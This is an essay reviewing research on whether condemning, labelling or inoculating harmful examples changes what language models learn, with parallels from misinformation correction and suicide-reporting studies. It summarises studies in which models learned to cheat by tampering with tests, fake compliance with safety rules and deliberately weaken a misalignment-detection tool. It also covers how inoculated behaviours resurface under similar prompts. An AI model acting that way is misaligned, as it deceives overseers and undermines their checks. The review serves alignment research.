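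If this carries over to text about AI, most existing condemnation does little good, because its authors write as people judging a machine. However, in the smaller model, which had 1.7 billion parameters, even first-person comments improved choices in AI dilemmas by only about two points, so the comparison cannot show how third-person comments would affect those choices in a larger model. All the models also went through post-training in which the assistant reflected on its values in the first person. The gain on AI dilemmas depended on the comments matching this post-training, so third-person comments may have failed because they didn't match it.

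The harmful documents were also general web text, selected for their content and not for any connection with AI, so they do not show whether an assistant trained on a writer's condemnation of a misbehaving AI would come to resemble the AI or the writer. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, did use accounts of AI misconduct with a researcher's comment attached. However, the comment attributes the misconduct to a special mode of operation and says that the AI otherwise behaves well, so it changes the claim about how AI systems normally behave as well as the judgement of the misconduct.

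## When the claim is remembered and the warning is forgotten

People can remember a claim after forgetting that it came with a warning. Someone who reads that shark cartilage does not help arthritis may later find the link between the two familiar without remembering where it came from, and conclude that cartilage helps. If this happened often, campaigns against false claims would spread them.

Psychologists have looked hard for this boomerang effect and mostly failed to find it. There is better evidence that corrections wear off and that a false claim can keep some influence after people learn it is false. A claim can also affect a language model more than the label attached to it does, but forgetting is probably not the reason.

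### Three warnings and three days

The proposed mechanism has three steps. A claim becomes more familiar each time people encounter it, even when they are told it is false. Their memory of the context, including the word "false", then fades faster than the familiarity. Once they have forgotten the context, they take familiarity as a sign of truth, which is usually reasonable because most of what they hear is true.

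In *How Warnings about False Claims Become Recommendations*, Skurnik, Yoon and colleagues (2005) tested this on 32 adults aged 18 to 25 and 32 aged 71 to 86. Each person studied 36 health claims, such as "Aspirin destroys tooth enamel". After each claim, the word "true" or "false" appeared for a second and a half. Half the claims appeared once and half appeared three times, always with the same label. Either half an hour or three days later, participants sorted these claims and some new ones into "true", "false" and "new".

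After half an hour, repeated warnings helped. Older adults misremembered as true 28% of the false claims they had seen once and 17% of those they had seen three times. After three days, repetition did older adults harm, and they misremembered 28% of the claims seen once and 40% of those seen three times. Younger adults still benefited from repetition after three days, when their error rate was 24% for claims seen once and 14% for claims seen three times.

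Repetition had little effect on how often older adults made the opposite mistake, remembering a true claim as false, so they were not just generally confused. Their results after half an hour also show that they had taken in the labels and must have forgotten them later.

The effect is small in absolute terms. Each person saw nine false claims once and nine three times, so a rise from 28% to 40% means about one more mistake per person. Only about half of the older adults took the test after three days. Ecker and his co-authors criticised this experiment for having no baseline group, and without one it cannot show a backfire.

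In a second experiment, older adults saw some claims twice with question marks and learned that they were false only on the third viewing. Twenty minutes later, they called 35% of these claims true, compared with 24% of the false claims they had seen once. A label seems to work less well when it comes after the claim is familiar. But every claim eventually received a label, so Skurnik and colleagues could not tell whether a late warning was better than none.

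### Attempts to find a backfire

Ecker and colleagues ran three experiments with 1,718 people in total, under conditions that should favour a backfire. They used obscure claims, corrected them with only the word "FALSE" and a red cross, and in most conditions waited a week before testing. They mainly measured how far people agreed, from 0 to 10, with statements that would make sense if the false claims were true. In the second experiment, people who had seen neither claims nor corrections scored 5.01. The others scored as follows.

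| What people saw | Score about a minute later | Score a week later |
|---|---|---|
| The claims only | 5.22 | 5.51 |
| The claims marked false | 3.65 | 4.99 |
| The claims, then the claims marked false | 3.49 | 4.98 |

The corrections worked well at first. A week later, people who had seen them were back at the baseline, but not above it. Only those who had seen the claims without corrections ended up more misinformed.

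The first experiment found a small backfire, with a reasoning score of 5.40 after a correction and 5.06 without one, although people's direct ratings of the claims showed no such difference. The larger second experiment did not reproduce it. In the third, corrections still reduced misinformed reasoning after a week, except among people who held a complicated pattern in memory while reading them, and even they did no worse than the baseline. Taken together, the reasoning scores were about nine times more likely if there was no backfire than if there was one.

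Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer (2020), in *Searching for the Backfire Effect*, reviewed the literature and concluded that backfire effects are not robust. The idea of a familiarity backfire goes back to an unpublished experiment in which people who read a flyer of myths and facts about the flu vaccine viewed vaccination less favourably than people who did not. A direct replication failed. The review also cites a meta-analysis of ten studies in which repeating the false claim in a correction made no significant difference.

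Poor measurement may explain many of the reported backfires. Swire-Thompson and colleagues found backfires in 37% of cases where researchers measured belief with a single question, but in only 8% of cases where they used several. Answers to a single question vary a lot by chance, so when researchers ask the same question before and after a correction, regression to the mean can look like a backfire.

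*Correcting vaccine misinformation* reports a failure to replicate another vaccine experiment, this time with several questions per measure. The researchers added a group that saw only the myths, labelled as myths, because such a bare correction should be especially likely to backfire.

Denials of claims that the audience has never heard may be an exception. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* discusses an earlier experiment whose results conflict with those of several others. It suggests that the corrections in that experiment were odd enough to break the norms of conversation, though it could not confirm this. People seldom deny something that nobody has asserted, so an unprompted denial may suggest that there is something to deny. The audience would be drawing an inference from the message, like the inference that nobody would pay to fight a rare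 problem, so the effect would not depend on forgetting.

Corrections might also backfire because people defend their political views against them. In a 2010 experiment, conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that it had. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2019) tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people. They chose polarised issues, where a backfire seemed most likely, and found none. According to Swire-Thompson and colleagues, backfire effects have appeared almost only in subgroups, and the subgroups have differed from study to study. One of their examples is the boomerang that Hart and Nisbet found among Republicans.

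### What a corrected claim leaves behind

A correction can fail in other ways that are easily mistaken for a backfire. It may convince people at first and then wear off, as in the table above. People may also accept a correction and still reason from the false claim, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. Someone who learns that a report of arson was mistaken might still mention arson when asked why the building's owner looked nervous. In both cases, the correction works less well than intended but does no harm.

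Continued influence is much better established than backfire. One explanation for it is that a question can bring a familiar claim to mind automatically, while remembering the correction takes effort. Results for true claims in the second experiment by Ecker and colleagues fit this explanation. On a scale from 0 to 10, people who had seen true claims marked "TRUE" rated their belief in them at 5.56 straight away and 5.71 a week later, compared with 3.77 among people who had not seen them. For false claims marked "FALSE", belief rose over the week from 2.37 to 3.99, close to the 4.29 of people who had not seen them. Familiarity and the remembered label both favour belief in a true claim, but the label counts against a false one, and familiarity outlasts memory of the label.

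Familiarity also affects belief less when people are thinking about accuracy. Repeating an uncorrected claim reliably makes people more inclined to believe it, but Swire-Thompson and colleagues describe a study in which this effect disappeared when participants had to rate the statements for accuracy.

### How people store a negation

The experiments so far put the label beside the claim, but in ordinary language the label is often a small word inside the sentence, such as "not". Mayo, Schul and Burnstein (2004), in *"I am not guilty" vs "I am innocent"*, compared two accounts of how people remember such sentences. A person might store the idea of guilt with a separate tag meaning "not", and later forget the tag. Or the person might recode "not guilty" as "innocent", which leaves no tag to forget.

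How people remember a negated description depends on whether an opposite comes easily to mind. In one experiment, 224 Hebrew-speaking students read descriptions of people and judged whether various behaviours fitted them. Some descriptions used words with a ready opposite, such as "warm", and others used words without one, such as "responsible" or "romantic". After five minutes of word puzzles, the students wrote down the original descriptions from memory. They lost the negation in 38% of the negated descriptions without a ready opposite, so that "not responsible" became "responsible", but in only 14% of those with one. They sometimes remembered "not warm" as "cold", which keeps the meaning.

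Half the students saw a red background instead of the word "not" when a description was untrue, which is a closer parallel to a warning label. The table shows how often students in each group remembered a description without its negation.

| Description | "Not" in the sentence | Red background |
|---|---|---|
| With a ready opposite | 10% | 19% |
| Without a ready opposite | 45% | 30% |

Students therefore did not always forget a separate label more easily. Mayo and colleagues suggest that students had to think harder about what the unfamiliar red signal meant, which may have helped them remember it when there was no opposite to use instead.

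By the same logic, a human reader could easily store "the AI did not lie to its engineers" as "the AI was honest with its engineers". "The AI did not copy itself to a second server" is riskier, because no single opposite comes to mind.

### A negation in the prompt

When a language model answers a prompt that contains a negation, it can draw on both the claim and the word "not" at every step. By then, all that remains of a training document is its effect on the model's parameters. The difference is much like that between a person with a page in front of them and one who read it three days ago. A model could therefore understand every negation in its prompts and still have learned little from those in its training text.

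Some models have trouble with negation even in prompts. Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) found in *Language models are not naysayers* that GPT-3 and similar models were often insensitive to it. Elkins and Chun (2026) tested 16 newer models in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, using 14 moral dilemmas, such as whether a hospital may override a patient's refusal of treatment. They asked the models to agree or disagree that "they should" take the action and, separately, that "they should not".

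The four smallest open models agreed with the proposal 24% of the time and with its negation 23% of the time. The paper reports the second result as 77% endorsement because it counts disagreement with a prohibition as support for the action. The word "not" seems to have made hardly any difference to the answers, although a habit of disagreeing with everything would produce the same figures. Human coders also found that the forced choice between "agree" and "disagree" overstated how often models endorsed an action.

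Commercial models were mostly steadier, but agreement between models still fell from 73% to 59% when the proposal contained "not". The version of Grok 4.1 that reasons before answering was 57% less sensitive to the phrasing than the version that doesn't. This suggests that models can handle negation better when they take more steps to work out what a prompt means, but pretraining on a document includes no such steps.

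### Labels in training text

A model can nevertheless learn during training which labels mark unreliable statements. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) showed this with a 2.8-billion-parameter model in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They gave famous people meaningless aliases and trained the model on definitions linking each alias to a person, such as "xyz Cleopatra". Each definition contained one of two tags, which were random strings. Separate training examples contained questions and answers about the aliases. The answers always matched the definitions with one tag and never matched those with the other.

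The researchers then trained the model on new definitions with the same tags but no questions or answers. When they asked it questions about these definitions, the model relied more on those with the reliable tag. It had learned to predict the text of both kinds about equally well, so the tag affected whether the model used a definition rather than how well it memorised it.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants to label false claims in training text, but the effect was small and had limits:

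- In the first stage, the model absorbed part of what the unreliable definitions said. It answered slightly worse about those aliases than about aliases with no definition at all.
- The tag mattered less at the end of a definition. When the researchers asked directly who an alias stood for, a tag in that position had no effect, and on other questions its effect was weaker than usual.
- On those direct questions, definitions with a tag the model had never seen worked better than definitions with the reliable tag. The researchers could not explain this.

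The position result is relevant to warnings at the end of a document, which come too late to affect how the model predicts the account above them. But a one-line definition is very different from a story, and the researchers did not test longer texts.

The gap between the tags grew as the tags more consistently indicated whether a definition was right. It was also larger in bigger models and first became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters. The largest current models may therefore respond more to signs of unreliability than this one did, if other training text shows what those signs mean.

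### Correcting a model after training

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied the opposite order, in which a model learns a false claim and then reads a correction. For each of 24 false claims, they trained a copy of Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents that treated the claim as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. One claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The model trained on that claim used 450°F even in practical tasks such as writing software for an oven.

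The researchers then told the models, in a prompt, that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. This only slightly lowered their belief in the false claims. The same challenge lowered belief much more when a model had learned a claim only from an earlier instruction in its prompt. Most of the trained beliefs also survived a four-turn debate with another model that pointed out contradictions.

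*Believe It or Not* also found that claims contradicting basic knowledge were more fragile. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text stating it. People similarly rely less on familiarity when a task draws their attention to accuracy.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to make a model's beliefs from its prompt as strong as beliefs from training. The researchers trained a model to write documents consistent with whatever facts its prompt listed. The trained model held those facts more firmly than an ordinary model with the same prompt, but it still abandoned them under repeated push-back more readily than models trained on documents about a single fact.

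These results resemble continued influence in people, because in both cases a claim still has an effect after it is corrected. They suggest that telling an assistant in its prompt to disregard stories about scheming AI may not undo what it learned from them. But the synthetic documents presented their claims as true, so the experiments do not show how a model would learn from documents that presented the same claims as false.

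### "False" is not the same label as "wrong"

In people, the effect requires forgetting the label, but a model can retain a label even when it doesn't help, as Enkhbayar's model did with "DO NOT USE". The experiment with aliases suggests that whether a label helps depends on whether the model has learned to treat labelled claims differently.

Condemning an act, unlike labeling a claim false as the human experiments did, does not deny that the act happened, so readers can remember the condemnation and still believe the description. A model would also have little reason to learn that condemned acts did not happen, since other texts usually confirm that they did.

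The mechanism is more relevant to text that denies or disclaims something, such as a novel, a hypothetical scenario in a safety paper or a company's statement that its model does not deceive users. A model can learn that fiction is a poor guide to dragons because so much other text treats dragons as imaginary. Learning the same about scheming computers may be harder, since probably few texts describe AI systems doing their work without scheming. The label "fiction" would then protect a model less from stories about AI than from stories about dragons. This is a guess based on the experiment with tags, which did not involve fiction.

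Training text that contains a denial can still have the intended effect, as Hu and colleagues' documents about a Claude that never hacks rewards mostly did. Those documents also described honest work, so the models could learn what Claude does as well as what it doesn't do. Similarly, describing someone as "innocent" instead of "not guilty" gives a human reader an idea to remember in place of guilt.

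## Confining bad behaviour to a marked context

A warning works on people by giving them a reason. Someone who reads that a mushroom is poisonous leaves it alone because they do not want to die. A label in training text can reduce a behaviour without giving a reason, provided it appears wherever the behaviour does and nowhere else. The model learns to expect the behaviour only after the label, so the behaviour becomes rare when the developer deploys the model without it.

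The tags on unreliable definitions worked in a similar way, but on claims rather than behaviour. Condemnation could also act as a label, since in the behaviour-by-framing formula it only has to distinguish misdeeds from good deeds. Labels designed to confine bad behaviour to a marked context work fairly well, although some of the behaviour still appears outside that context. Ordinary condemnation lacks most of the properties that make these labels work.

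### Labelling text as good or bad

Korbak, Shi and colleagues ran an early test in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). They trained small models, with 124 million parameters, on 3.3 billion tokens of text. An automatic classifier scored each sentence for toxicity, and the researchers put a token meaning "good" or "bad" in front of it. To generate text, they prompted the model with the good token. The classifier scored this text at an average toxicity of 0.0011 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0141 for text from a model trained in the ordinary way.

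The labelled model was trained on all the toxic sentences, yet it wrote less toxic text than a model trained without the most toxic documents. Labels worked much better in front of single sentences than in front of whole documents. However, they did not make the model safe against adversarial prompts. When another model searched for prompts that would elicit toxic text, toxicity kept rising through all ten rounds.

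In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) both rewrote and labelled harmful training text. They used other models to find harmful web text and rewrite the milder cases to explain the danger. They turned the worst cases into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, and into short moral lessons. They also scattered a warning token through harmful text, at 5% of positions. When generating text, the trained model could then drop the continuations after which the token was most probable.

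The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded against models with 1.7 billion parameters. The researchers measured this after some further training on mathematics problems, which tends to weaken safety training. From the third row on, each row adds something to the row above.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
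| Rewritten harmful text added | 33.6% |
| Refusals added | 25.1% |
| Moral lessons added | 20.0% |
| Warning token added | about 8% |

Removing harmful text made the model slightly worse, which Maini and colleagues attribute to the model never learning how to respond to such material. The rewritten text and the moral lessons both helped, and both come close to condemnation. But they also changed what the text said, so the improvement does not show what condemnation alone would do.

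Maini and colleagues also argue that the warning token has to be there from the start, because a model trained with it only later ended up at about 30%. That model seems to have begun from ordinary web text, without the rewriting, refusals and lessons. It is fairer to compare the fall of about 9 points (from 38.8%) when the token was added late with the fall of about 12 (from 20.0%) when it was there from the start. The second fall is still much larger as a proportion, but the advantage of starting early is smaller than the paper suggests.

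### Asking for the bad behaviour

Developers cannot label bad examples that they fail to notice, and even a few can badly affect a model's behaviour. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained models on about 15,600 worked solutions to a number puzzle, 1.2% of which cheated by tampering with the test. One model did not learn to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, but it cheated 96% of the time when it was trained on these solutions before reinforcement learning.

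Inoculation prompting leaves the examples in such data unchanged and adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the idea at the same time, in separate papers both called *Inoculation Prompting*.

In their simplest experiment, Tan and colleagues trained a model to answer mathematics questions using answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model picked up both habits. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and removed it after training, the model answered in English, still often in capitals. In a later experiment on emergent misalignment, adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to examples of insecure code almost eliminated the wider misbehaviour, although the model still wrote insecure code.

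Wichers and colleagues trained a model on programs that passed the one visible test and failed the hidden ones. When the training instructions asked for that kind of program, the model later wrote more correct programs and cheated less than a model trained without such instructions.

Tan and colleagues explain the effect by surprise. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that an answer is a single token to which the model gives probability p. The push that training gives to the answer's score is then

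push = 1 − p

If the model gives a malicious answer a probability of 1%, the push is 0.99. An instruction that asks for malice might raise the probability to 90%, which cuts the push to 0.10. The model then learns little from the example, so there is little that could spread to other situations.

Several results fit this explanation. Wichers and colleagues found that unrelated instructions, such as one not to write in the language C#, protected much less. Instructions that elicited more of the bad behaviour before training generally protected better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, the model did not yet follow instructions, so no instruction elicited the behaviour. Tan and colleagues taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. The instruction "You are Bob" then protected against Spanish about as well as the plain instruction did.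 A similar attempt with Alice, who wrote in capitals, worked less well.

### What the model learns anyway

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) shows that an inoculated model may have learned the behaviour thoroughly and tied it to the instruction. If surprise fully explained inoculation, the model would simply have learned less. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format. When they asked for its name in that format, 31% of the model's answers were "Hitler". Most models trained with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" almost never gave that answer without the instruction, but the rate was close to 100% when the researchers put it back.

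Other wordings also brought back the Hitler persona, including "When roleplaying, be funny!" and, more worryingly, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". The effect varied greatly between training runs, and a different inoculating instruction left far fewer such triggers. In the experiment with insecure code, even "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" produced misaligned answers from inoculated models, but not from the original one. The models had evidently linked the behaviour to something looser than the meaning of the instruction. A prohibition shares most of its words with the corresponding request, so it can trigger the same behaviour.

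The leak is smaller when a model trains on answers it wrote itself under the instruction. Dubiński and colleagues taught GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions. When given the exact training instruction, it gave misaligned answers to other questions 11.6% of the time if it had trained on its own answers, and 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. When it had trained on its own answers, similar and opposite instructions no longer triggered misaligned answers. In another model, including written reasoning in the training examples also reduced the leak.

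*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes a different remedy that doesn't rely on wording. During training, developers attach a set of extra parameters that already produces the unwanted behaviour, and they remove it before deployment. Across nine experiments, this suppressed bad behaviour better on average than inoculation prompting, with much weaker accidental triggers, but the margin over the best alternatives is uncertain.

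### When a prohibition seems to backfire

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published the result that looks most like a boomerang effect. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, they gave a pretrained model hints about how to cheat, then trained it in real programming environments where cheating earned rewards. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to consider harmful goals and fake compliance with safety rules. When the researchers asked it to help with code for the safety study, it produced a deliberately weak tool for detecting misalignment.

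The researchers then varied the instruction the model saw during this training. According to Dubiński and colleagues, permission to cheat reduced the wider misalignment by 75 to 90%. Misalignment was far higher when the instruction strictly prohibited cheating. The Decoder reports that the warnings increased it, but gives no figures. It is therefore unclear whether the prohibition did worse than no instruction at all, which would be a boomerang effect, or only worse than permission.

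Either way, the cause differs from anything proposed for people who resist a health campaign. Training rewarded the model for cheating under both instructions. With permission, the model was doing as it was told, but after a prohibition, every reward strengthened disobedience to its developers along with the cheating. Breaking explicit rules for a reward is a much broader habit than exploiting a faulty test, so it is more likely to show up elsewhere. A company teaches its sales staff something similar if it forbids them to mislead customers but pays bonuses to those who do. The bonuses cause that problem, so wording the ban more gently would not fix it.

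On this account, a prohibition should not cause this harm if the model never gains by breaking it. Jose and Stastny's experiments offer some indirect support, since misalignment rose only in the runs that learned to cheat. Permission in the prompt also worked in their open model, but they mention another replication of the Anthropic study, by Golechha and colleagues, that found no measurable benefit.

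When the permission is given also seems to matter. Dubiński and colleagues report that MacDiarmid and colleagues tried a variant in which they recorded the model's attempts first and added the permission afterwards. Training on the edited records did not prevent the wider misalignment. A judgement that an author adds to a finished account of an AI's misdeed is more like this failed variant than like an instruction the model was following when it acted.

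According to The Decoder, Anthropic already uses this kind of permission in training Claude, as a backstop for cheating that Anthropic fails to detect. But Jose and Stastny note that an inoculating instruction can make a model learn to cheat faster, and two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues checked became more willing to misbehave on request.

### A new token for misbehaviour

When ordinary words are used to mark a context, bad behaviour can spread beyond it, partly because the same words appear in other prompts after an assistant is deployed. O'Brien and colleagues tried to avoid this by using a new token that appears in no other text. Such a token has no meaning to a model at first, and prompts unrelated to the behaviour do not inoculate against it, so the researchers had to give the token a meaning before using it.

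The researchers trained a base model with 120 billion parameters on 300 million tokens of documents, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. The documents described AI systems in a quarantine mode, named by the new token, in which they were allowed to misbehave for research. After general training on 200,000 conversations, the researchers trained the model on harmful financial, medical and sporting advice, with an instruction placing it in quarantine mode. They then tested it without the token.

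The model that had read the documents gave risky advice at a rate of 0.21, compared with 0.49 for a model that trained under the same instructions but had not read the documents. On six tests of wider misalignment, the average rate was 0.17, compared with 0.41. Harmless features of the advice carried over much better. When the training answers were in German or Shakespearean English, the model often kept writing that way outside the quarantine mode.

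Part of the benefit did not depend on describing misbehaviour. The researchers also wrote documents in which the mode made an AI bring up baking or the Golden Gate Bridge, or changed nothing. These still lowered wider misalignment by 13 points on average, compared with 20 for the documents about misbehaviour. The gap was larger for risky advice itself, at 9 points compared with about 31. The model may have learned partly that the mode is a separate context, regardless of how an AI behaves in it.

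The boundary leaked all the same. None of the test prompts in this table contained the new token.

| Prompt describes the model as | Risky advice | Wider misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| An AI assistant | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| An AI assistant in sandbox mode | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| An AI assistant in simulation mode | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| An AI assistant in quarantine mode | 0.51 | 0.37 |

The protection against risky advice disappeared when the prompt contained the ordinary word "quarantine". "Sandbox" and "simulation" are a bigger practical problem, because developers use both words when they test models.

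The method's results were also hard to reproduce in models of other sizes. It had no consistent effect on a model with 30 billion parameters, and in one with 550 billion it reduced wider misalignment but hardly changed risky advice. The researchers had tuned their settings for a model between these two sizes, so the settings may explain these results more than size does. Using more documents did not help either. In a separate series of runs, the rates were 0.26 and 0.19 with 300 million tokens, and 0.38 and 0.26 with 1.8 billion.

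Plain inoculation prompting, which needs no special documents, did better than the documents on risky advice and about equally well on wider misalignment. The documents did better in one reinforcement learning experiment, where only dangerous advice earned reward. Every run with the full set of documents stayed close to zero, while at least one run with inoculation prompting did not. When the reward also depended on following formatting instructions, inoculation prompting again did better.

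### Condemnation as a label

These experiments suggest that a framing can limit what a model learns from bad examples if it reliably marks a context that deployment lacks. The most effective instructions asked for the bad behaviour or allowed it, so the effect does not depend on disapproval.

Most condemnation of AI misbehaviour is a poor marker by this standard. It often comes too late, after the misdeed has been described. Many accounts of misconduct carry no condemnation, and much condemnation is aimed at AI systems that only annoyed their users. Similar language can also appear in deployment, where an assistant's instructions may forbid deception in much the same words that a critic would use to condemn it. Given the result with "Never adopt any unexpected characters", such an instruction may not always steer the model away from the behaviour it names.

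Two equally severe texts could also have different effects. A heading such as "A shameful case of AI deception" makes the deception that follows easier to predict, much as an inoculating instruction does. In a story where an AI deceives engineers who have forbidden it to, the rule may make the deception harder to predict, and the story also portrays disobedience. If surprise matters in documents as it does in prompts, the text with the heading should do less harm. This prediction is an extrapolation from experiments in which the model itself was answering a user.

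Examples are also easier to confine with a label than claims are. The insecure programs in Tan and colleagues' data were answers to a particular instruction, so a model could tie them to that instruction. A statement that advanced AI systems deceive their testers applies to such systems everywhere, even if the text calls the deception disgraceful. The documents about the quarantine mode limited their claim by stating that the same systems behave well elsewhere, but the misbehaviour still came back when a prompt mentioned a sandbox.

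## Suicide reporting: imitation, detail and stories of recovery

Suicides often increase after the media widely publicise a suicide, and may decrease after stories about people who came through a suicidal crisis. What a story describes seems to matter a great deal. Guidelines therefore mainly ask journalists to leave out certain details and to report how people cope. They don't ask journalists to condemn suicide more strongly.

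Suicidal crises often pass, and help is available. The International Association for Suicide Prevention lists services on its website.

Most journalists who report a suicide mean to inform readers, not to dissuade them from suicide. Imitation after a report is therefore a boomerang effect only in a loose sense. The same is true when a model learns to misbehave from news about AI misbehaviour.

### Why a report might lead to imitation

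The American sociologist David Phillips named the imitation of publicized suicides the Werther effect in 1974, after the hero of a novel by Goethe. Several European countries had banned the novel in the belief that readers were imitating its hero's suicide. Before Phillips's study, the evidence was mostly anecdotal, and Émile Durkheim had argued in 1897 that imitation was too rare to affect a society's suicide rate, as Domaradzki (2021) recounts in *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?* Phillips looked at 33 months in which an American newspaper carried a front-page report of a suicide. Suicides rose in 26 of them, according to the World Health Organization (WHO) guide for journalists, *Preventing suicide* (2023).

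Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, in *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (2020), suggest at least three ways in which a report could have this effect:

- Readers may identify with the person who died.
- A report may tell someone who is already considering suicide about a method, or bring a known method to mind more easily.
- Repeated reports may make suicide seem a normal or acceptable answer to difficulties.

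People can identify with someone because they are similar, such as being the same age or facing the same problem, or because they admire them. Domaradzki calls these horizontal and vertical identification. Research he reviews suggests that the suicides of entertainers and political figures lead to imitation but those of famous villains do not, which fits the idea that admiration matters. *Determining the effects of films with suicidal content* (Till, Strauss and colleagues, 2015) gives more direct evidence from an experiment. Suicidal tendencies rose among more vulnerable viewers of a film that ended in suicide, particularly those who identified with the protagonist.

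There is less direct evidence that reports make suicide seem normal. In *Media Exposure of Suicidal Behaviour*, a review of six earlier reviews, Sufrate-Sorzano, Di Nitto and colleagues (2023) offer this effect only as a possible reason why it helps to avoid repeated reports and stories that present suicide as inevitable.

Population figures can partly distinguish between these explanations. If reports only spread knowledge of a method, they could change which methods people use without changing the total number of suicides. If they also lead people to identify with the person who died, or make suicide seem acceptable, the total should rise too, especially after the death of someone widely admired.

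### What the 2020 meta-analysis found

Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues collected 31 studies that compared suicides before and after media reports, and based their main results on the 20 with a lower risk of bias. The rate ratio in the table is the suicide rate after the reports divided by the rate expected without them.

| Reporting | Outcome | Studies | Rate ratio | 95% confidence interval |
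|---|---|---|---|---|
| A celebrity's suicide | All suicides | 14 | 1.13 | 1.08 to 1.18 |
| A celebrity's suicide, with the method | Suicides by the same method | 11 | 1.30 | 1.18 to 1.44 |
| Any reporting on suicide, per extra article | All suicides | 5 | 1.002 | 0.997 to 1.008 |

Suicides rose by 13% after reports of a celebrity's suicide, typically over the following four weeks. Suicides by the method the celebrity had used rose by 30%, though from a smaller base. Because the total also rose, knowledge of a method cannot be the whole explanation. Suicides rose by 17% after reports about entertainers and by 8% after reports about other celebrities, as one would expect if identification matters.

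The studies count deaths in whole populations, so they cannot show that the people who died had seen the reports. Their results vary widely, and the celebrity studies show signs of publication bias. If studies that found no effect went unpublished, the 13% figure is too high. It fell to 10% when the researchers added the weaker studies, and also when they kept only one of three studies about the same actor. WHO rejects the explanation that reports merely hasten deaths that would have happened soon anyway, because suicides do not fall by a corresponding amount afterwards.

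Counting studies is less informative, because the result depends heavily on which studies a reviewer includes and a small study counts as much as a large one. Of the 98 original studies that Domaradzki reviewed, 69 found harm, 16 found no imitation, four found protection and nine had mixed results. An earlier meta-analysis of 55 studies found an apparent Werther effect only 36% of the time, but Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues criticise its unclear selection of studies.

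The result for reporting in general does not prove that ordinary coverage is harmless. It is an estimate of the effect of one extra article, usually on the following day. If the effects of each article multiply, the confidence interval for ten extra articles runs from a fall of about 3% to a rise of about 8%. The studies also grouped all kinds of articles together, so the effects of harmful and helpful ones could have cancelled out.

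### Fiction

The evidence on fiction is more limited. *Systematic review and meta-analyses of suicidal outcomes following fictional portrayals of suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Kirchner and colleagues, 2021) found only 12 usable studies, six on suicides and six on suicide attempts. Only two studies in each group had a moderate risk of bias, and the rest had serious weaknesses.

The two better studies of suicides, one from the United States and one from Canada, examined the Netflix series *13 Reasons Why*. Together they found that suicides among young people, its target audience, rose by 18% after its release (95% confidence interval 9% to 27%). This estimate is for one series, not fiction as a whole, and mental health organisations had criticised that series for its explicit imagery and for portraying attempts to get help as futile. The two better studies of suicide attempts together found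 a rise of 33%, but the interval ran from a fall of 16% to a rise of 109%.

An earlier meta-analysis found no imitation of fictional suicides. Niederkrotenthaler, Kirchner and colleagues object that it mixed population studies with laboratory experiments, and deaths with symptoms of depression. Their own review avoids this mixing, but that leaves very few studies to combine, and the review shows likely publication bias. Two of the review's authors also led the two studies of *13 Reasons Why*.

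This field depends heavily on a small group of researchers. Thomas Niederkrotenthaler of the Medical University of Vienna co-wrote both meta-analyses and the first study of the protective effect, and co-led the current version of WHO's guidelines. More work by independent groups would strengthen the findings, but this overlap is no reason to dismiss them.

Most older programmes had no clear effect. Some followed several characters with different outcomes, and one was about a suicide prevention service. The plot may therefore matter more than whether a story is true, although the older studies were also weaker.

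### Stories of recovery

In Mozart's *The Magic Flute*, Papageno considers suicide until three boys remind him of alternatives. Niederkrotenthaler, Voracek and colleagues (2010), in *Role of media reports in completed and prevented suicide*, named the protective effect of such stories after him. They analysed 497 articles published in Austria's 11 largest newspapers in the first half of 2005. For each article, they took the regions where more than 10% of people had access to it and compared the suicide rate in the week after publication with the rate two weeks earlier.

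Suicide rates tended to fall after articles about people who had found a way to cope with a crisis. They tended to rise after repeated reports of the same suicide, though the correlation was only 0.12, so repetition accounted for between 1% and 2% of the variation. Rates also tended to rise after articles built around expert opinion or statistics. This may well be because newspapers consult experts and print statistics when suicides are already rising. But if such articles do cause harm, people who write soberly about suicide as a social problem have reason to worry, and perhaps so do people who write AI safety reports.

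*Is the narrative the message?* (Hawley, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues, 2022) found a similar pattern in a study of 6,367 articles in the Toronto media. It classed 2,882 as potentially harmful because they reported a celebrity's suicide or described the method of someone else's. It classed 355 as potentially protective because they offered hope, help or alternatives and did not mention any suicidal act. Over the following four weeks, suicides tended to increase after the potentially harmful articles and decrease after the potentially protective ones, with little change after the rest.

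However, the analysis treats each article as a separate event. The harmful articles averaged about 14 a week over four years, so the same deaths followed many of them, and there is much less evidence than the number of articles suggests. The number of protective articles also rose from 54 in 2011 to 130 in 2014, so any other change in the city over those years could affect the comparison.

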